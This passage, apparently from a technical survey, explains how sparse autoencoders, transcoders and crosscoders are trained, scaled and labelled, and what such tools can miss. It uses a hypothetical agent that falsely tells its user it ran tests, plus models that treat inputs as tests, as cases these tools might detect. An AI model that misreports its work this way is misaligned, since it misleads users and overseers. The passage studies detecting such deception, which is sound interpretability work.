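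The latents helped generate hypotheses that could be tested without an SAE. Two heads in one layer of GPT-2 Small both seemed to do induction. The latents of one suggested that it needed at least two matching tokens in a row, so Kissane and colleagues took passages with such matches and replaced one of the matching tokens. That head's average attention to the token that should come next fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while the other head's was still 0.43. They could explain what the heads moved and from where, but not what determined which token the heads attended to.

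### Why a token attends to another

The choice depends on the head's score for each pair of tokens, which is the dot product of a query and a key that the head calculates from the residual stream. If an SAE has already split the stream at each of the two tokens into latents, the score splits too. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) sets out, it becomes

$$s=\sum_{i,j} z_i\,z'_j\,s_{ij}+\text{other terms},$$

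where $z_i$ is a latent's value at the token doing the attending, $z'_j$ is a latent's value at the token it attends to, and $s_{ij}$ depends only on the weights. Each term is the contribution of one pair of latents. The other terms come from constant offsets and, in practice, from whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The heads that carry "Sally" forward attend to names in general, and match more specifically on the names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the latents for aunt and uncle names from the keys alone, the model suggested generic aunt names instead.

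Another of their cases is closer to the problem of telling whether a model represents a statement as false. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. The researchers found no clear evidence for the mechanism they expected, in which the model works out the banana's colour and compares it with the one in the question. A latent for plausible properties was active in the first case and one for discordant statements in the second, yet both received strong input from broadly similar latents on the word "banana". The difference was in which attention heads attended to "banana", with one set doing so when the colour fits and another when it doesn't. Strengthening a "red" latent and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". A list of active latents would have shown whether the model treated the statement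 as plausible or discordant, but not how the attention heads checked the colour against "banana".

However, a score alone does not explain attention, because the model turns a head's scores into weights that add up to one. A token with a high score can still receive little attention if another token's score is higher. Kamath and colleagues can see these competing scores but have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. In many models, the score also depends on the distance between the tokens, which the latents do not capture.

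Other researchers decompose the queries and keys directly. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a pair of dictionaries, one for queries and one for keys, that learn to reproduce the attention pattern rather than the query and key vectors. Most of the variation in attention scores is among low scores that get almost no weight, so an ordinary SAE would use many of its latents to represent differences that have no effect. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look for small subspaces in which queries and keys line up, rather than sparse latents, and attribute attention scores to those subspaces.

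### Features spread over several layers

Each dictionary described so far covers one layer, but many features persist across several. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) imagine two features that remain in the residual stream for five layers and combine to form a third, which is present in the last three of those layers. Separate SAEs for each layer would need 13 latents in total to describe these three features. Several layers may also each contribute part of a feature, so that no single MLP output contains all of it.

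Their answer is the crosscoder, which reads several layers at once and gives each latent one value but a separate decoder direction for every layer:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{l}W^{l}h^{l}+c\Big),\qquad \hat h^{l}=b^{l}+\sum_i z_i\,v_i^{l}.$$

In an 18-layer model, a crosscoder had a clearly lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of latents, though at large amounts of training compute it needed about twice as much as the SAEs to reach the same loss. A latent's direction often drifted from layer to layer, even where the latent remained strong. A direction for deception found at one layer may therefore work less well at another, even if the model represents deception at both.

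A basic crosscoder can use later layers to compute a latent that helps reconstruct an earlier one, so it can't show which layer first contained the information. Lindsey and colleagues also tried a "weakly causal" version, in which each latent reads a single layer and reconstructs only that layer and later ones. Gemma Scope 2 has crosscoders of this kind, each covering four layers.

The cross-layer transcoder applies the same idea to MLP layers. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the MLP output there and at every later layer. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced all the MLP layers of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder. On prompts where the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence, the modified model's top prediction matched the original's in 50% of cases. Ordinary transcoders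 with the same total number of latents did worse. On an example prompt in Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that a cross-layer transcoder also needed fewer latents than single-layer ones to account for a given share of the influence on the output. Training cross-layer transcoders takes a lot of compute, and Google released them only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

A cross-layer latent can shorten an explanation by making a computation that takes the model several steps across layers look like a single step. Lindsey and colleagues warn that the resulting causal picture probably differs from the model's actual mechanism. These explanations also take attention patterns as given. In a prompt that asks for the initials of the fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" appeared to have very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly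 by changing where the model attends, which their method does not trace.

Kamath and colleagues found it hard to trace attention between transcoder latents several layers apart, because information can travel between them through too many chains of heads to list. They therefore went back to residual-stream SAEs at every layer, which break the chains into single steps, but this made links through the MLP layers depend on the input again.

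The residualised SAE removes the repetition between layers more cheaply. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *ReSAE*, choose a few layers and fit a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts the residual stream at one from the stream at the one before. They then train the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict,

$$h^{(2)}-\big(A\,h^{(1)}+c\big),$$

and add the prediction back when they reconstruct the full activation.

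In Pythia-1.4B, the residualised SAEs explained less of the variance than ordinary ones (78–86% compared with 82–90%). But when the researchers replaced all four chosen layers with reconstructions made from the original activations, the residualised SAEs degraded the model's predictions less at every sparsity level. In a live run, where each SAE receives activations already altered by earlier replacements, ordinary SAEs did better with very few active latents and residualised ones did better with 160 or 320. Residualising can also make a behaviour harder to read from a later layer's SAE. If the model represents its input as a test early on and carries this forward, the linear map may predict it and leave the later SAE little to detect, so a researcher would have to read the earlier dictionary as well.

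### Choosing a site

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* divides its advice in a similar way. It recommends residual-stream SAEs at a few layers for finding latents connected to a behavioural trait, and the release provides these at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through each model. About 262,000 latents, with 30 to 60 active per token, should suit most users. For tracing how a model arrives at an output, it recommends transcoders with skip connections at every layer, and perhaps only 16,000 latents in each, because the computation needed for tracing grows quickly.

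When an agent tells its user that it ran a set of tests but did not, a residual-stream SAE applied to the tokens of the report could help show whether the model represents the report as false. If a relevant latent is active there, a crosscoder could show in which of the layers it covers the representation appears. An attention-output SAE could trace part of the representation to an earlier token, such as one in the log line where the tests should have started, and query-key pairs could help explain why the model attended to that line. Transcoders could suggest how the MLP layers turned this information into the wording of the report, a hypothesis that causal tests would need to check.

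The order matters because someone who started with the MLP or attention output of a single layer might find no sign of deception if another layer had already written it into the residual stream.

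## What it takes to train dictionaries on large models

A researcher who does not know where a model represents a behaviour would ideally have a dictionary for every site in every layer. For a large model, this means running the model on billions of tokens, storing petabytes of activations, and training dictionaries that together have far more weights than the model.

Gemma 3 27B, for example, has 27 billion parameters, 62 layers and a residual stream of 5,376 numbers per token. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B is similar, with 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per token, according to the Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which introduces public SAEs for the Qwen models.

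### Producing the activations

Running a language model takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, or 54 billion operations per token for Gemma 3 27B. One run gives the activations at every site, so this stage takes about as much compute for a hundred dictionaries as for one.

The difficulty is collecting the model's activations fast enough. Programs called inference servers run large models efficiently by cutting long texts into chunks, merging tokens from unrelated texts into one batch, and spreading the model over several processors. But they have no built-in way to save activations, and this rearranging makes it hard to tell which token an activation belongs to.

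The interpretability company Goodfire modified one of these servers to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion parameters. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the server copies each batch of activations to a spare area of the processor's memory, so the model can keep running while other processes move the copy to disk and match each activation to its text and position. At 100 tokens per second, processing 3 billion tokens would take about a year. Goodfire reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight processors, so ten such machines need about six hours. The activations came from a single layer and took up about 33 TB after compression.

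### Storing, shuffling and reading them

One activation from Gemma 3 27B takes up 10,752 bytes at two bytes per number, whereas the token itself fits in four bytes. Storing activations for a billion tokens at one site therefore takes about 10.8 TB. Storing them at three sites in each of the 62 layers, or 186 sites in total, would take about 2 petabytes (2,000 TB) if the vectors at all three were equally wide.

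*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google's first project on this scale, for the Gemma 2 models. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens and stored about 22 petabytes of data, at four bytes per number. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes.

The alternative to storing activations is to rerun the language model whenever an SAE needs data. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them even once. Storage also let them retrain SAEs with new settings. Regenerating makes more sense for a team that already knows its settings and needs each activation only once, or that doesn't have enough fast disk space.

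Neighbouring activations come from the same text and tend to resemble each other, so reading them in order would produce unrepresentative batches. Lieberum and colleagues shuffled them in groups of about a million. They suspect a more thorough shuffle would help little but did not check this systematically.

Reading the data back can also be a bottleneck, because SAEs are so shallow that each training step is very short. An SAE with 131,072 latents processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's chips. Training a single SAE on Gemma 2 9B at full speed required more than a gigabyte of data per second. Servers therefore loaded each chunk of data into memory once and passed it to several SAEs training on the same site with different sparsity settings.

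### Holding and updating the weights

A dictionary of 262,144 latents for Gemma 3 27B has about 2.8 billion weights, because each latent has an encoder direction and a decoder direction of 5,376 numbers each. Training with Adam, the usual algorithm, also requires storing a gradient and two running averages for each weight, which brings the total to about 45 GB at four bytes per number. One dictionary is manageable, but 186 of them would have about 500 billion weights, nearly 20 times as many as the language model. McDougall and colleagues trained more than a trillion weights across all five sizes of Gemma 3.

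Engineers can spread a dictionary's training over several processors in two main ways. Each processor can hold a full copy of the dictionary and handle part of the batch, but the processors must then combine their gradients for all 2.8 billion weights at every step. Alternatively, each processor can hold some of the latents and handle the whole batch. The processors then mainly have to add up their contributions to the reconstructions, which for a batch of 4,096 activations contain 22 million numbers, 1/128 as many as the gradients. Lieberum and colleagues split all but their smallest SAEs by latent. For the smallest, moving data onto the processors took longer than the update, so they divided the batch instead.

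Splitting an SAE's latents across processors is harder with TopK, because the $k$ largest inputs could be on any processor. Gao and colleagues divided their largest SAE into 512 parts and reduced communication between them by limiting the number of candidates from each part.

The update consists mainly of six large matrix multiplications. Computed in full, each takes about 2.8 billion operations per token, for a total of about 17 billion. But when perhaps 50 of the 262,144 latents are active, almost all of this work is multiplication by zero. Gao and colleagues wrote routines called sparse kernels that skip this work without changing the result. The encoder still has to compute every latent's input to determine which ones are active, so one of the six multiplications remains and the saving approaches a factor of six.

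Even with this saving, a full set of dictionaries takes a lot of compute. One dictionary now takes 2.8 billion operations, compared with 54 billion for running the model, but 186 dictionaries together take roughly ten times as many operations as running the model. The first Gemma Scope had more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity, and the project used more than 20% of GPT-3's training compute.

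Some ways of improving SAE quality require more compute. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few SAEs to preserve the language model's predictions as well as its activations, aiming to favour latents that affect what the model does next. Each step of this fine-tuning has to run the rest of the language model on the SAE's reconstruction and pass gradients back through it, and the team limited it to a short final phase of training.

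### Keeping latents alive

A latent that is inactive on a token normally receives no gradient from that token. If it is never active, nothing moves its directions towards the activations, so it stays dead while still taking up memory and compute. Researchers usually count a latent as dead if it has not fired in 10 million tokens.

Dead latents become more common as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, of which 2%, 35% and 65% respectively were dead. The largest SAE therefore had only about 12 million working latents, roughly four times as many as the middle one, though it was eight times the size.

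Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they did nothing to prevent it. They made two changes. First, they started each latent with its encoder and decoder directions parallel, so that it initially responds to the same direction that it writes. Second, they gave dead latents a task of their own. If $e=h-\hat h$ is what the SAE failed to reconstruct, the dead latents with the largest inputs (typically 512 of them) produce an estimate $\hat e$ of it, and the loss becomes

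$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\alpha\,\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2,$$

with $\alpha$ typically 1/32. This auxiliary loss, known as AuxK, gives the dead latents a gradient and adds about 10% to the compute. With both changes, only 7% of the latents were dead in an SAE with 16 million. The Qwen Team used the same loss and reports negligible numbers of dead latents in almost all of its SAEs.

Attention outputs are a harder case. In *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) found that attention outputs use much less of the available space than the residual stream or MLP outputs. In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping 39% of the dimensions was enough to recover 99% of the model's loss for attention outputs, while the residual stream needed 97%. If an SAE's directions are initialised at random, many will point largely into the unused part of the space.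 Sites that used less of their space had more dead latents, though Wang and colleagues caution that they have not established the causal mechanism.

Their remedy is to start all the directions inside the subspace that the activations occupy. They combined this with a variant of Adam that does not update a weight when its gradient is zero, whereas ordinary Adam keeps updating it for a while based on earlier gradients. With a million latents on attention outputs, the two changes cut the share of dead latents from 87% to below 1%. Choosing the starting directions this way helps little at sites where the activations already span nearly all dimensions.

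A dictionary with fewer dead latents is not necessarily better. At the largest sizes Wang and colleagues tested, the special starting directions alone left more latents dead than AuxK did, but gave better reconstructions. Many of the latents AuxK revived evidently contributed little.

### Scaling laws for latents and data

Gao and colleagues asked how much a larger dictionary improves the reconstruction. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the model, and fitted a formula to the error that remained once training had converged. With $M$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the fraction of variance unexplained is approximately

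$$e^{-0.50}\,k^{0.26}\,M^{-0.017-0.042\ln k}+e^{-1.32}\,k^{-0.085}.$$

The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, but the second stays the same. With 32 active latents, the formula gives an error of 0.36 for a million latents and 0.30 for 16 million, and adding more latents cannot bring it below 0.20. Allowing more latents to be active lowers this limit, but only slowly. Gao and colleagues suggest that part of an activation may be unstructured noise, or may have structure that an SAE cannot easily represent.

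Larger dictionaries also need more data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as $M^{0.65}$, where $M$ is the number of latents. Compute per token also grows with $M$, so ten times as many latents need about 4.5 times as many tokens and 45 times as much compute. Training for the SAE with 16 million latents used 40 billion tokens and stopped before convergence for lack of compute. Larger language models also needed more latents to reach the same error.

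Templeton and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed compute budget between the number of latents and the number of training steps. They measured success by the training loss, including the L1 penalty. With the best division, the loss fell roughly as a power law in compute, and the ideal number of latents grew somewhat faster than that of steps. They used this trend to decide how long to train the SAE with 34 million latents.

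Templeton and colleagues also tested which concepts had latents, since a lower loss is not the goal in itself. They took 100–200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the SAE's training data. More common concepts were more likely to have a latent. The chance passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents, which for the largest SAE is about one occurrence in 12 million tokens.

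By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues expect the necessary data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, which would make compute grow with the square of that number. Going from 12 million live latents to a billion would then take about 7,000 times as much compute. Gao and colleagues' exponent gives about 1,500 times, but they expect that trend to break down because there would be fewer and fewer relevant tokens per latent.

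Some of the extra capacity also goes into dividing up concepts that already have latents. Where the smallest SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. Meanwhile, the largest SAE had latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, although Claude could name them all. Templeton and colleagues think they may be orders of magnitude short of a full set of features. Extracting all of them from every layer with current methods would, in their view, take much more compute than training the language model did. (A missing latent does not mean that the information is missing from the reconstruction, since latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.)

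Changing the training text may take less compute than enlarging the dictionary. Suppose a model represents its own report as false once in every 100 million tokens of web text, but once in every 10,000 tokens of transcripts from agents under pressure. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about 100 million live latents to include this feature if trained on web text, but about 10,000 if trained on the transcripts. This would work only if the frequency that matters is the one in the SAE's training data, rather than the model's. Templeton and colleagues could not separate the two because the SAE's training data was so similar to Claude's.

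Their SAEs were not trained on any text formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant. More recent projects have used training data closer to the way people use the models. McDougall and colleagues first trained SAEs on ordinary text, then fine-tuned them for the chat versions of Gemma 3 on the models' responses to real users' prompts. This takes less compute than training new SAEs from scratch, and the latents remain comparable with the originals.

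### Dictionaries that span several layers

A cross-layer transcoder needs many more weights than separate transcoders do, because its latents also write to later layers. With $L$ layers, a latent in the first layer has $L$ decoder directions, one in the second has $L-1$, and so on. If every layer has the same number of latents, the number of decoder matrices is

$$L+(L-1)+\dots+1=\frac{L(L+1)}{2}.$$

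Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, so a cross-layer transcoder for it would need 1,953 decoder matrices, compared with 62 for separate transcoders. With 16,384 latents per layer, the separate transcoders would have about 11 billion weights in total and the cross-layer transcoder about 177 billion. Doubling the number of layers would roughly quadruple the cross-layer total. This helps explain why Google made cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models.

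Without sparse kernels, compute would also grow with the square of the number of layers. The kernels make the decoder's compute depend on the number of active latents, and total compute then grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They do not reduce the number of weights, so McDougall and colleagues spread the decoder over many processors.

They also saved training time by building each multi-layer dictionary from single-layer ones, which train faster. Joining these directly produced many duplicates, because latents in different layers often represented the same concept. So they went through the layers in order, and each time they chose a latent, they excluded the most similar latents in later layers. The combined dictionary started with more active latents than they wanted, so they gradually reduced the number over 50,000 steps.

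In a crosscoder built this way, the decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting points throughout training. McDougall and colleagues take this as evidence that single-layer latents are a good approximation to what the crosscoder needs. Alternatively, starting from those directions may have kept training from finding features that are visible only across layers. Comparing it with a crosscoder trained from random directions could help settle this.

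### Sharing, routing and factorising

Training fewer dictionaries also saves compute. *Group-SAE* (2024) proposes sharing each SAE across a group of layers. With groups of four, a 62-layer model would need 16 residual-stream SAEs instead of 62. The drawback is that a feature's direction often drifts from layer to layer, and a shared latent has only one decoder direction with which to approximate all of these directions.

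Other designs reduce the work of the encoder, which uses the most compute once sparse kernels are in place. Gao and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues both suggested routing in 2024. Routing divides the dictionary into groups, and a small extra network selects one group for each activation. If a dictionary of 262,144 latents has 64 groups, the encoder computes the inputs of only 4,096 latents per token, plus 64 scores for the groups. This reduces compute about 63-fold, but the SAE still has to store all its weights. Each activation can also use only the latents in its own group, so a feature that occurs in many kinds of text may need a separate copy in each group.

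*Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) instead builds latents from shared parts. For each group of latents, the encoder computes two short lists of numbers, then combines every number in the first list with every number in the second. Two lists of eight give 64 latents from 16 dot products instead of the usual 64. The combination acts like a logical "and", so a latent is active only if both of its parts are. In most settings, the method reduced compute substantially with only a small change in the variance explained. However, latents in the same group can no longer have fully independent encoder directions.

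### The largest models with public dictionaries

Dictionaries that cover every layer are publicly available for models of up to about 35 billion parameters. Gemma Scope 2 is one such set, and *Qwen-Scope* is another, covering the residual stream at every layer of seven models. Two of these, with 30 and 35 billion parameters, are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of such a model has many alternative MLPs, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them.

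The compute needed to train a dictionary on the residual stream depends on the stream's width rather than the number of experts. In the Qwen model with 35 billion parameters, the stream has only 2,048 numbers per token, so a dictionary of 131,072 latents has about 540 million weights. A dictionary of 81,920 latents for Qwen3.5-27B, which has a wider stream, has 840 million. A dictionary with a given number of latents therefore takes less compute to train for the 35-billion-parameter model than for the smaller one.

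Public SAEs are much scarcer above this size. Goodfire has released SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The largest model with public dictionaries appears to be DeepSeek R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* presents two SAEs for it, one trained on general reasoning and one on mathematics. Few outside researchers can run a model of this size, so Goodfire also published databases of the texts that most strongly activate each latent.

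Goodfire used its activations from Kimi K2 Thinking to train an SAE and steer the model's written reasoning, but announced no public release of that SAE. Openly available models have continued to grow. Lv (2026) reports in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* that in July Moonshot AI released the weights of a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, about four times as many as DeepSeek R1 has.

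## Giving latents a meaning, and testing the label

The latents in a newly trained dictionary have numbers but no labels. Before a researcher can report that a latent for deception is active, someone has to find which of perhaps 262,144 latents fits that label. Language models now do most of the labelling, because no team could read through examples for every latent.

### From active texts to a label

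*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that later studies have reused. It first runs the language model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of web text and records where each latent fires. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B, about 15% never fired on this sample and another 15% fired no more than 200 times. On text closer to the SAE's training data, only 1% never fired. A latent for something rare in the sample may therefore get no label, or one based on very few examples.

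For each latent, the program then picks 40 passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens on which the latent fires and lists how strongly it fires on each. Llama 3.1 70B reads these and writes a short description. One latent fired on "return", "retreat", "regression" and "circle back", and Llama described these as words for movement or change that often indicate a return or reversal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels scored little better than Llama's, and both were about as good as a person's.

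Passages of 32 tokens suit latents that represent words and phrases, but Paulo and colleagues expect the pipeline to do badly on latents that depend on longer text. These could well include a latent that activates when the model treats a long conversation as a test.

### Scoring the label

The last step tests the label on passages the labelling model was not shown. In *detection*, a second model, the scorer, uses the label to predict whether the latent fires anywhere in each passage. Suppose the label is "returning to an earlier place or state" and five of ten passages activate the latent. If the scorer predicts that six passages are active and four of them are, it is right about those four and about three of the five inactive ones. The label scores 70%, while random guessing would average 50%.

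*Simulation*, the older method that Cunningham and colleagues used, takes the correlation between the scorer's prediction for each token and the latent's actual value. On "They will circle back soon", let the actual values be 0, 0, 2, 8 and 0, and let the scorer predict 0, 0, 6, 4 and 0 because it expects the verb to matter most. Both lists average 2. Multiplying their deviations from that average token by token and adding up gives 24, and the squared deviations add up to 48 and 32, so the correlation is

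$$\frac{24}{\sqrt{48\times32}}\approx0.61.$$

In a detection test, the same prediction would be entirely correct, because the latent does fire somewhere in the sentence.

*Fuzzing* falls between the two. The program highlights some words in each passage, and the scorer judges whether the highlighting fits the label. A label that names the right words but misses the context in which they activate the latent can score well on fuzzing and worse on detection, so Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one test. On 81 latents, fuzzing scores agreed best with human ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection.

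Testing a label costs much more than writing it. Paulo and colleagues estimate that, at 2024 prices, writing a million labels with Llama 3.1 70B costs $200, testing them by detection costs about $5,900, and testing them by simulation costs at least $36,000. Other estimates differ widely. EleutherAI, the research group that built the pipeline, put the cost for 1.5 million GPT-2 latents at $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 latents, including $45 for scoring. At Paulo and colleagues' rates, the lowest of these, labels for all 186 sites in Gemma 3 27B, with 262,144 latents at each, would cost about $10,000, and detection scores another $290,000.

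### What a good score can hide

Many pipelines show the labelling model only the passages on which a latent fires most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that this produces short, specific labels that are good at ruling out inactive passages but miss many of the weaker activations. If the test passages also come from the top of the range, the score won't reflect these misses. The "biding time" latent in Claude 3 Sonnet fires strongly on dialogue about revenge, so the label "plotting revenge" might pass such a test but fail on most of the text that activates the latent. Sampling from the whole range helps, though it sometimes makes labels too vague. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, still used only the strongest passages, having GPT-5 mini label 36,864 latents from the top 16 for each.

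A latent can also fail to fire on texts that match its label, and the usual test rarely detects this. Suppose that 1,000 of a million passages contain deception, and that a latent fires on 100 of those and on nothing else. A detection test takes 50 active passages and 50 random inactive ones. Only about one such test in 22 would include any deceptive passages among the inactive ones, so with a good scorer the label "deception" scores close to 100%, although the latent misses 90% of the deception. Detecting these misses requires inactive passages chosen because they match the label.

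Random passages are also poor at showing whether a label belongs to one latent in particular. In Marcílio-Jr and Eler's dictionary, at least five latents have labels that amount to "decorative symbols that mark menus, lists or headings". Each label might score well, but a reader couldn't use them to tell the five latents apart. If five latents were labelled "deception", one might respond to accusations of lying and another to card tricks. Part of the problem is that the labels are written in free text, which can be vague and inconsistent. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses a structured language instead. Its labels were as accurate as free-text labels, and more concise and consistent.

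Averaging the scores over a whole dictionary causes a further problem, which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate with a deliberately bad SAE. Most of its latents each respond to one specific pair of words, and a small remainder does nearly all the reconstruction. To put numbers on this, let 99,900 latents each fire on one token in 100,000 and score 0.9, and let 100 latents each fire on 30% of tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is 0.90. On a typical token, however, about one readable latent is active alongside 30 unreadable ones. Smith and colleagues recommend also weighting each latent's score $s_i$ by how often it fires, $f_i$:

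$$\frac{\sum_i f_i s_i}{\sum_i f_i}\approx0.13.$$

In real SAEs for Gemma 2 9B, latents that fired more often tended to be less interpretable. Unweighted averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern across SAE designs. When latents were weighted by how often they fired, nearly all the SAEs became less interpretable as more latents were active per token. The weighted average is a better guide to what a researcher will find on an ordinary token, but a latent for a rare behaviour contributes almost nothing to it, so that latent's label needs to be tested separately.

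An agent can test a label by writing passages, checking which of them activate the latent, and revising the label before testing again. For a "deception" latent, it might try an honest report, a mistaken one and a false one with nearly the same wording. Lamsiyah and colleagues list agentic testing, from a 2026 study, among the methods for checking a label against unseen matches and near misses. The standard pipeline fixes the label before scoring it, so a bad score gives the researcher a reason to distrust the label but isn't used to improve it. Agentic testing takes many model calls per latent, so it is easier to justify for the few latents behind an important claim than for every latent in a dictionary of millions.

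### What triggers a latent and what it makes the model write

All these labels describe the text on which a latent fires, but some latents are easier to describe by their effect on the output. In a late layer of Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model write words about reputation. No simple property of the input explains when it fires, and its input-based label scored only 0.6 on detection.

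To score an output label, researchers have the model write text with and without the latent strengthened (a form of steering), then measure how much more likely a scorer rates the label after reading the altered text than the unaltered text. Strengthening a latent enough can make any model repeat one word, which is trivial to describe, so they compare latents only at equal strength, measured by how much the intervention changes the model's predictions. Latents with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly higher output scores. Some latents that look meaningless when labelled by their inputs may therefore need an output label instead.

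An input label can therefore be evidence that a latent responds to deception as a topic, and an output label can be some evidence that the latent causes deception, but neither establishes that the model represents its own report as false.

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reads a latent's input and output roles from the weights, without sample texts or a labelling model. For inputs, it compares the latent's encoder direction with every token in the vocabulary, as Dunefsky and colleagues did with their surname latent. For outputs, it multiplies the decoder direction by the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final residual stream into next-token scores, to find which tokens the latent promotes. One latent in Gemma 2 9B promotes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "coldest".

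The method counts a latent as semantic if its top ten tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if its effect is concentrated on few tokens. On the output side, about a quarter of the latents in two Gemma 2 models passed, though the cut-offs are a matter of choice. In Llama 3.1 8B, almost none passed in the first layers and over half passed in the last, while the pattern was reversed on the input side. Early latents in that model seem to recognise tokens and late ones seem to predict them, so input labels may suit early latents and output labels may suit late ones.

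Removing latents confirmed the predictions about outputs. In 88–100% of pairs, removing a semantic latent changed the score of its top token more than removing a non-semantic one from the same position did. But a latent that fails the test may still matter, for instance by changing where the next layer attends. A latent for a property such as "this report is false" could easily fail, because the property has no obvious set of tokens.

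### Labels for models that have learned nothing

A good label score should mean that the SAE has found something the model learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights, then labelled 100 latents per SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

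Scores for the trained and random versions were similar in the larger models, but the trained version did better in the smallest. As a control, Heap and colleagues also gave a trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of a token, and the scores fell almost to chance.

One explanation, suggested by the control, is that a random network still turns the same word into a recognisable vector, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread across different tokens. In random models, latents mostly fired on one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained models, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if those layers represent more abstract properties.

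Defenders of SAEs emphasized this in an online discussion of the paper's first version, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* (the salmon comes from a study that cast doubt on brain imaging). One pointed out that single-token latents are the easiest to label, and that all three examples from random models in the paper's appendix were single-token. Others recalled that Bricken and colleagues had tried random weights in 2023. That team also found latents for single tokens such as "file" and "nature", but could make little sense of the rest.

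Heap and colleagues largely agree. They object to treating a high average score as proof that SAEs capture what trained models have learned, but they do not claim that SAEs miss it. A latent that fires on many differently worded lies would be much harder to explain as an effect of token identity.

### Dictionaries with random parts

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE instead. One version freezes the decoder directions at their random starting values and trains everything else, and another does the same with the encoder directions. A "soft-frozen" version trains the decoder directions but keeps each one at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. If the standard tests measure whether an SAE has found real features, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than these versions.

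The label scores barely differed. On one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 160 of 73,728 latents active per token, the average was 0.90 for a fully trained BatchTopK SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. With a frozen encoder, about 30% of the latents still scored above 0.7. The same SAEs gave these results on three other tests:

| SAE | Explained variance | Classifying text from one latent | Editing one fact without changing others |
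|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Full training helped more often than the headline result suggests. Across two models and three layers, fully trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on classification and 20 of 30 on editing.

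The "soft-frozen" constraint is also fairly loose. A cosine limit of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature. A purely random direction in this model would typically have a cosine of about 0.02. However, the results largely held when the researchers tightened the limit to 0.95, which lets a direction reach a cosine of at most about 0.3. Classification fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, and editing from 0.73 to 0.68.

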